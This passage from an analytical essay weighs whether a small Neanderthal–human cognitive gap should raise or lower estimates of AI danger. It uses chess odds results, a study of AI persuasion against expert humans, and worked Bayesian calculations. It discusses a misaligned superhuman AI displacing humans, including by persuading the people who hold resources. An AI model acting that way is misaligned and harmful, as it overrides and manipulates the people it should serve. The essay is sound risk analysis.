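| Liang | knight | mostly blitz | lost 9.5–4.5 |
| Benjamin | knight | classical | led 4–3 with one game left |

In chess, extra material can clearly offset a very large gap in skill, and the amount needed depends heavily on thinking time. Nakamura could expect to score almost nothing against an engine with equal material, but he scored about a third of the points with an extra rook. Benjamin came out ahead with only an extra knight because he had time to think.

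Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an engine that keeps the board chaotic until its opponent overlooks something. Nobody who started a rook up won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Accuracy here measures how close a player's moves come to an engine's choices. An advantage is worth less when keeping it takes near-perfect play. Even so, the engines do not win from every position. In March 2026, the same project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) was offering $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games against a version that gives up a queen for a knight.

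Humans would have a very large head start over a superhuman AI. They own the power stations, chip factories and armies, and the AI would begin with whatever they gave it. The chess results suggest that such a head start would matter most in a slow contest and least in a quick one. But unlike a chess player, who can't win over the opponent's pieces, an AI could gain resources by persuading the people who hold them.

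### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also measured that ability, in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared how much their ratings changed with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

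Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the AI by 12.9. The AI moved opinion about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did, which is a clear lead but far from control over what people think. No individual human did better than the AI by more than chance would explain.

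The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human length and speed did. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it tied almost exactly with the coached debaters. Much of its advantage apparently came from making more claims, about 37 per conversation against 12 for the limited version, and their accuracy made little difference.

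In a second kind of test, people could donate part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The same sort of system was thus about 1.5 times as effective as experts at one task and more than three times as effective at another.

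Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation study, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. Participants had also volunteered for the conversation and were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that 14 minutes of a stranger's attention is hard to get outside a study.

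These results look more like levelling off than runaway growth, at least within one conversation. But the AI didn't need to be a better debater, word for word, to win, because it was faster. A company can also run as many copies as it can pay for, so an AI that moved each person only a little could still have far more influence than any human debater, who can't talk to a million people at once.

### Why standard deviations run out

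The response curves measured the gap in SDs, but an AI far above the human range can't be placed on that axis, because an IQ score only ranks people against each other. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people and set the average to 100 and the SD to 15, so a score of 145 means only that about one person in 740 does as well or better. If scores followed a bell curve perfectly, the cleverest of eight billion people would be about 6.3 SD above average, with an IQ of about 195. Above that there is nobody to rank against, so an IQ of 300 has no meaning.

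A single number works for people because their abilities are correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at puzzles too. Machines don't follow this pattern. As Yudkowsky notes, a pocket calculator would beat Kasparov at multiplication, but it can do nothing except arithmetic. The best AI models of 2026 are much more general than a calculator, but still very uneven. They get nearly perfect scores on some tests built to be hard for them, but Claude still did none of Anthropic's AI research without human supervision. In the persuasion study, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones. An average of such uneven results would depend almost entirely on which tasks were included.

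Elo ratings extend beyond the best human because they are calculated from the results of contests, not from a player's rank within a population. A similar scale for power would need results from many contests between people and machines over things such as money, land or energy. So far, researchers have little more than a few thousand conversations about a £1 bonus.

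## How learning that the gap was small should change an estimate of AI danger

The small-edge and near-equality arguments both start from the finding that the cognitive gap was small, but they rely on different consequences of it. A small gap makes it less likely that cognition caused the replacement, which is a reason to worry less about AI. But if cognition did cause it, a small advantage in ability had a large effect, which is a reason to worry more. Probability theory offers a way to work out which consequence outweighs the other. The numbers used here are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

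Danger here means the chance that humans are displaced if somebody builds a misaligned superhuman AI. It leaves out the chance that anyone builds one. The starting assumptions are these:

- There is a 50% chance that cognition was decisive, meaning that without the gap Neanderthals would not have disappeared when they did.
- If cognition was decisive and the gap was small, the danger is 0.6.
- If cognition was decisive and the gap was large, the danger is 0.4.
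- If cognition was not decisive, the danger is 0.2, whatever the size of the gap.

The step from 0.4 to 0.6 assumes that a cognitive advantage that had a large effect when the gap was small would still have a large effect when the gap is much larger. The Neanderthal case fits other relationships between gap and effect equally well. The 0.2 is above zero because some reasons to fear a machine smarter than any human don't depend on Neanderthals.

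The calculation also needs the probability that the gap would turn out small if cognition was decisive, and the probability that it would turn out small if cognition was not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, a finding supports whichever explanation made it more likely.

### Case A: a small gap would rarely decide the outcome

Suppose the chance of a small gap is 0.2 if cognition was decisive and 0.6 if it was not. Imagine 1,000 worlds in which the Neanderthals disappeared:

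| | Small gap | Large gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition decisive | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Cognition not decisive | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Before anyone examines a skull, the danger is the average over all 1,000 worlds:

(100 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.4 + 500 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.32.

Learning that the gap was small leaves only the 400 worlds in the first column. Cognition was decisive in 100 of them, so its probability falls from 50% to 25%, and the danger becomes

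0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30.

If the gap had turned out large, 600 worlds would remain, with cognition decisive in 400. Its probability would have risen to two-thirds, and the danger to

0.667 × 0.4 + 0.333 × 0.2 = 0.33.

The small gap is slightly reassuring. If cognition caused the Neanderthals' disappearance, it was a more powerful cause than people had supposed, but it is now much less likely to have been the cause.

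### Case B: a small gap would often decide it

Now raise the chance of a small gap, if cognition was decisive, from 0.2 to 0.4, and leave everything else alone. The 500 worlds in which cognition was decisive then divide into 200 with a small gap and 300 with a large one. The starting danger is

(200 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.4 + 500 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.34.

It begins higher than in Case A because more of the worlds combine a decisive edge with a small gap. If the gap turns out small, 500 worlds remain and cognition was decisive in 200 of them, or 40%. The danger rises to

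0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36.

If the gap turns out large, cognition was decisive in 300 of the remaining 500, and the danger falls to

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32.

With the other numbers fixed, learning that the gap was small should raise the estimate of AI danger if the chance of a small gap, given that cognition was decisive, is above about 0.28, and lower it if the chance is below that.

Someone who doubts, as Schoenemann's team does, that such a small advantage had time to matter should choose Case A or something more extreme. Someone who thinks that small advantages compound, or that they acted at the level of whole bands, will be closer to Case B.

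Each of the two arguments, made alone, changes only one part of this calculation. The near-equality argument lowers the chance that cognition was decisive to 25% but does not change the danger that would follow if it was. In Case A that danger averages 0.44 before anyone knows the size of the gap (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4), so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.26. The small-edge argument raises the danger to 0.6 but leaves the chance that cognition was decisive at 50%, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

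| Estimate of danger | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the size of the gap is known | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Near-equality argument alone | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Small-edge argument alone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The small-edge argument also depends on the assumption about potency. If the benefits of an edge level off, so that a decisive edge implies a danger of 0.4 whatever the size of the gap, then learning that the gap was small lowers the estimated danger from 0.30 to 0.25 in Case A and to 0.28 in Case B.

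### Why both findings cannot be warnings

In Case A there was a 40% chance of finding a small gap and a 60% chance of finding a large one. Averaging the two possible new estimates, weighted by those chances, gives the starting estimate: 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.32. The same is true in Case B and with any other numbers, because the starting estimate is the weighted average of the estimates that might replace it. So if finding a small gap would raise the estimate of danger, finding a large gap must lower it.

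The two possible changes to the estimate of danger must balance once each is weighted by its probability, so the less likely finding changes the estimate more. In Case A the small gap was less likely, so it changes the estimate by 0.02, while a large gap would have changed it by 0.013.

Probability theorists call this the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations, as LessWrong's wiki entry on the rule explains. Its best-known name in discussions of AI comes from Yudkowsky, who set it out in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E, he starts from

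P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

The left side is what someone believes now, and the right side is the average of what they might believe after looking. A related idea in philosophy is the Reflection Principle, which is, roughly, that people should believe what they expect their future selves to believe. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a version amended for cases where people lose information along the way.

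Yudkowsky's main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. In the trials, a wicked life was taken as proof of guilt, but so was a good one, because witches supposedly tried to seem virtuous. Anyone following a single trial would hear only one of these arguments and might find it reasonable.

Finding a large cognitive gap and finding a small one can't both raise the same starting estimate of AI danger, or both lower it. When researchers thought Neanderthals were dim, their disappearance looked like a warning that the cleverer species wins. Now that the gap looks small, it is supposed to be a warning that even a slight edge is enough. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse, by saying that dim Neanderthals were too unlike us to be a lesson and that clever ones prove intelligence didn't matter.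 Any one of these four claims might still be right.

A worried person can stay worried after either finding. In Case B, the danger is 0.32 even if the gap was large, well above the 0.2 that applies if cognition was not decisive. The Neanderthals' disappearance may already have raised someone's estimate before they considered the size of the gap, and the rule applies only to the further change from learning that size.

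### The rule in arguments about AI

The closest published applications of the rule to historical analogies for AI concern brains and evolution, not Neanderthals. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) criticized predictions of when AI would match people that were based on comparing the computation used by brains and machines. He argued that anyone who learned in detail how each one works would see enormous differences, and that people should be able to predict this change of mind in advance.

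*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) works through the algebra and concludes that this doesn't break his own rule, though it sounds as if it does. If almost any fact would push an estimate the same way, the estimate is wrong today and should move now. One commenter gives the example of planning a project. People expect some setback to delay it, yet they plan as if everything will go smoothly. They should allow the extra time at the start.

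The same remedy applies to someone who would become more afraid of AI whether the gap turned out to be small or large. They should raise their estimate of the danger before looking at the skull evidence, and then expect that evidence to leave the estimate unchanged on average.

*The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024), a fictional dialogue about whether human evolution is a guide to AI, shows how easily people can misuse conservation of expected evidence. The pessimist asks the optimist for anything useful in the research literature, dismisses her example, and cites the rule to count her failure to find a good one as further evidence for his views. That would be legitimate only if a good example would have made him less sure, and a reader may doubt that he would have accepted any.

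In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls that in 2018 he overheard a person worried about AI say, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." Under that policy, observations could only increase the person's worry.

Carlsmith also argues that people can sometimes predict the direction in which their estimate will move, contrary to a common misreading. He imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They are 80% confident that they will become more worried. But the likely rise is only 8 points and the unlikely fall is 32, so the two cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

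The average of the estimates someone might later hold, weighted by how likely each is, should equal their current estimate. So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise the average would be above their current estimate, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case.

Carlsmith warns against applying this too strictly to numbers that people make up on the spot. In his example, someone pressed for the chance that the next US president will be a potato says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. It would be silly to conclude that they had received astonishing evidence in between. Carlsmith's own 2021 report put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled that estimate soon afterwards. He thinks his first estimate may have been wrong, and that getting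 the answer right matters more than staying consistent with an earlier mistake. Someone who first thinks carefully about Neanderthals in 2026 might likewise discover that their old estimate was poor, and change it by much more than the size of the gap would justify.

### Adding the shared-knowledge explanation

So far, every explanation other than cognition has had the same danger of 0.2. That is too crude, because the shared-knowledge explanation has its own implications for machines.

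Suppose the 50% chance that cognition was not decisive is split equally between shared knowledge and all other causes, and that a small gap has a probability of 0.6 under either. If shared knowledge was decisive, the danger from AI depends on how well AIs can copy and pool what they learn. Suppose the danger is 0.7 if they do this much better than people and 0.2 if they don't.

With Case A's other numbers and good copying, the starting danger is

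(100 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.4 + 250 × 0.7 + 250 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.445.

A small gap leaves 100 worlds in which cognition was decisive, 150 in which shared knowledge was, and 150 in which something else was. The danger is then

(100 × 0.6 + 150 × 0.7 + 150 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.49.

A large gap would have lowered the estimate to 0.42. A small gap lowered the estimate in Case A but raises it here, because much of the probability taken from the cognition explanation goes to shared knowledge, under which machines are even more dangerous. If copying doesn't work well, the danger under shared knowledge drops to 0.2 and the estimate returns to 0.30.

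The effect of a small gap on the estimate reverses when the danger under shared knowledge passes 0.36. Someone who puts the chance of good copying at 0.32 would be at that threshold, since 0.32 × 0.7 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the size of the gap would not change their estimate.

Vinding would presumably choose a figure near 0.2, since he thinks the large gain from accumulating knowledge can happen only once. Yudkowsky would choose a much higher figure, because he thinks people may have barely begun to share what they know. The only way to decide between them is to study AI systems.

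### Which number matters most

Going back to the simpler calculation, the table shows what happens to Case A's answer of 0.30 when each input in turn is 0.1 lower or higher:

| Input | Value used | Danger if 0.1 lower | Danger if 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger if cognition was not decisive | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| Chance of a small gap if cognition was decisive | 0.2 | 0.257 | 0.333 |
| Chance that cognition was decisive, before the finding | 0.5 | 0.273 | 0.333 |
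| Danger if cognition was decisive at a small gap | 0.6 | 0.275 | 0.325 |
| Chance of a small gap if cognition was not decisive | 0.6 | 0.314 | 0.289 |
| Danger if cognition was decisive at a large gap | 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The estimate of AI danger depends most on how dangerous AI would be if cognition was not decisive, because a small gap makes that the more likely case. This is the only input that does not rely on evidence about Neanderthals. Changing it by 0.1 moves the estimate by 0.075, nearly four times as much as learning the size of the gap did.

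Varying each input by 0.1 understates how much the dispute about the cause matters, because people's estimates of it differ by far more than that. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that cognition was decisive, even after learning that the gap was small, would put the danger at 0.22, while someone who thinks there is a 90% chance would put it at 0.56. Knowing the cause for certain would therefore be very informative, but measuring the gap more precisely cannot establish the cause.

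Starting well below 50% because specialists in the 2020 survey gave a cognitive advantage a low rating would probably count some evidence twice. Many of those specialists had presumably read the evidence that the two species' minds were alike, and adjusting for the small gap would use that evidence again. With a starting chance of 20%, Case A's danger would move from 0.25 to 0.23.

Classifying cognition as either decisive or not is also too simple. Villa and Roebroeks's *Neandertal Demise* (2014) concludes that single-factor explanations are no longer warranted. If cognition was one of several causes, the danger it implies would presumably be between 0.2 and 0.6, and the finding that the gap was small would change the estimate even less.

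The measurement is uncertain too, since the real gap could be larger than brain anatomy predicts. Someone who is 80% sure that the gap was small should take a weighted average of Case A's two results, 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.333, which is about 0.307. This is a little over one percentage point below the starting estimate of 0.32.

Even these modest changes are probably too large, because the starting assumptions make AI three times as dangerous if cognition was decisive 40,000 years ago as if it was not. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticises similar reasoning by noting that most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, but nobody would use that fact to estimate the casualties in Ukraine, since almost any direct evidence about that war would outweigh it. Likewise, for someone with direct evidence about AI, the cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance should make much less difference.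 If the three dangers were 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 instead of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, learning that the gap was small would move Case A's estimate from 0.38 to 0.375.

All these figures also apply only if a misaligned superhuman AI exists. If the chance of that were 20%, the original fall from 0.32 to 0.30 would reduce the overall risk of displacement from 6.4% to 6.0%.
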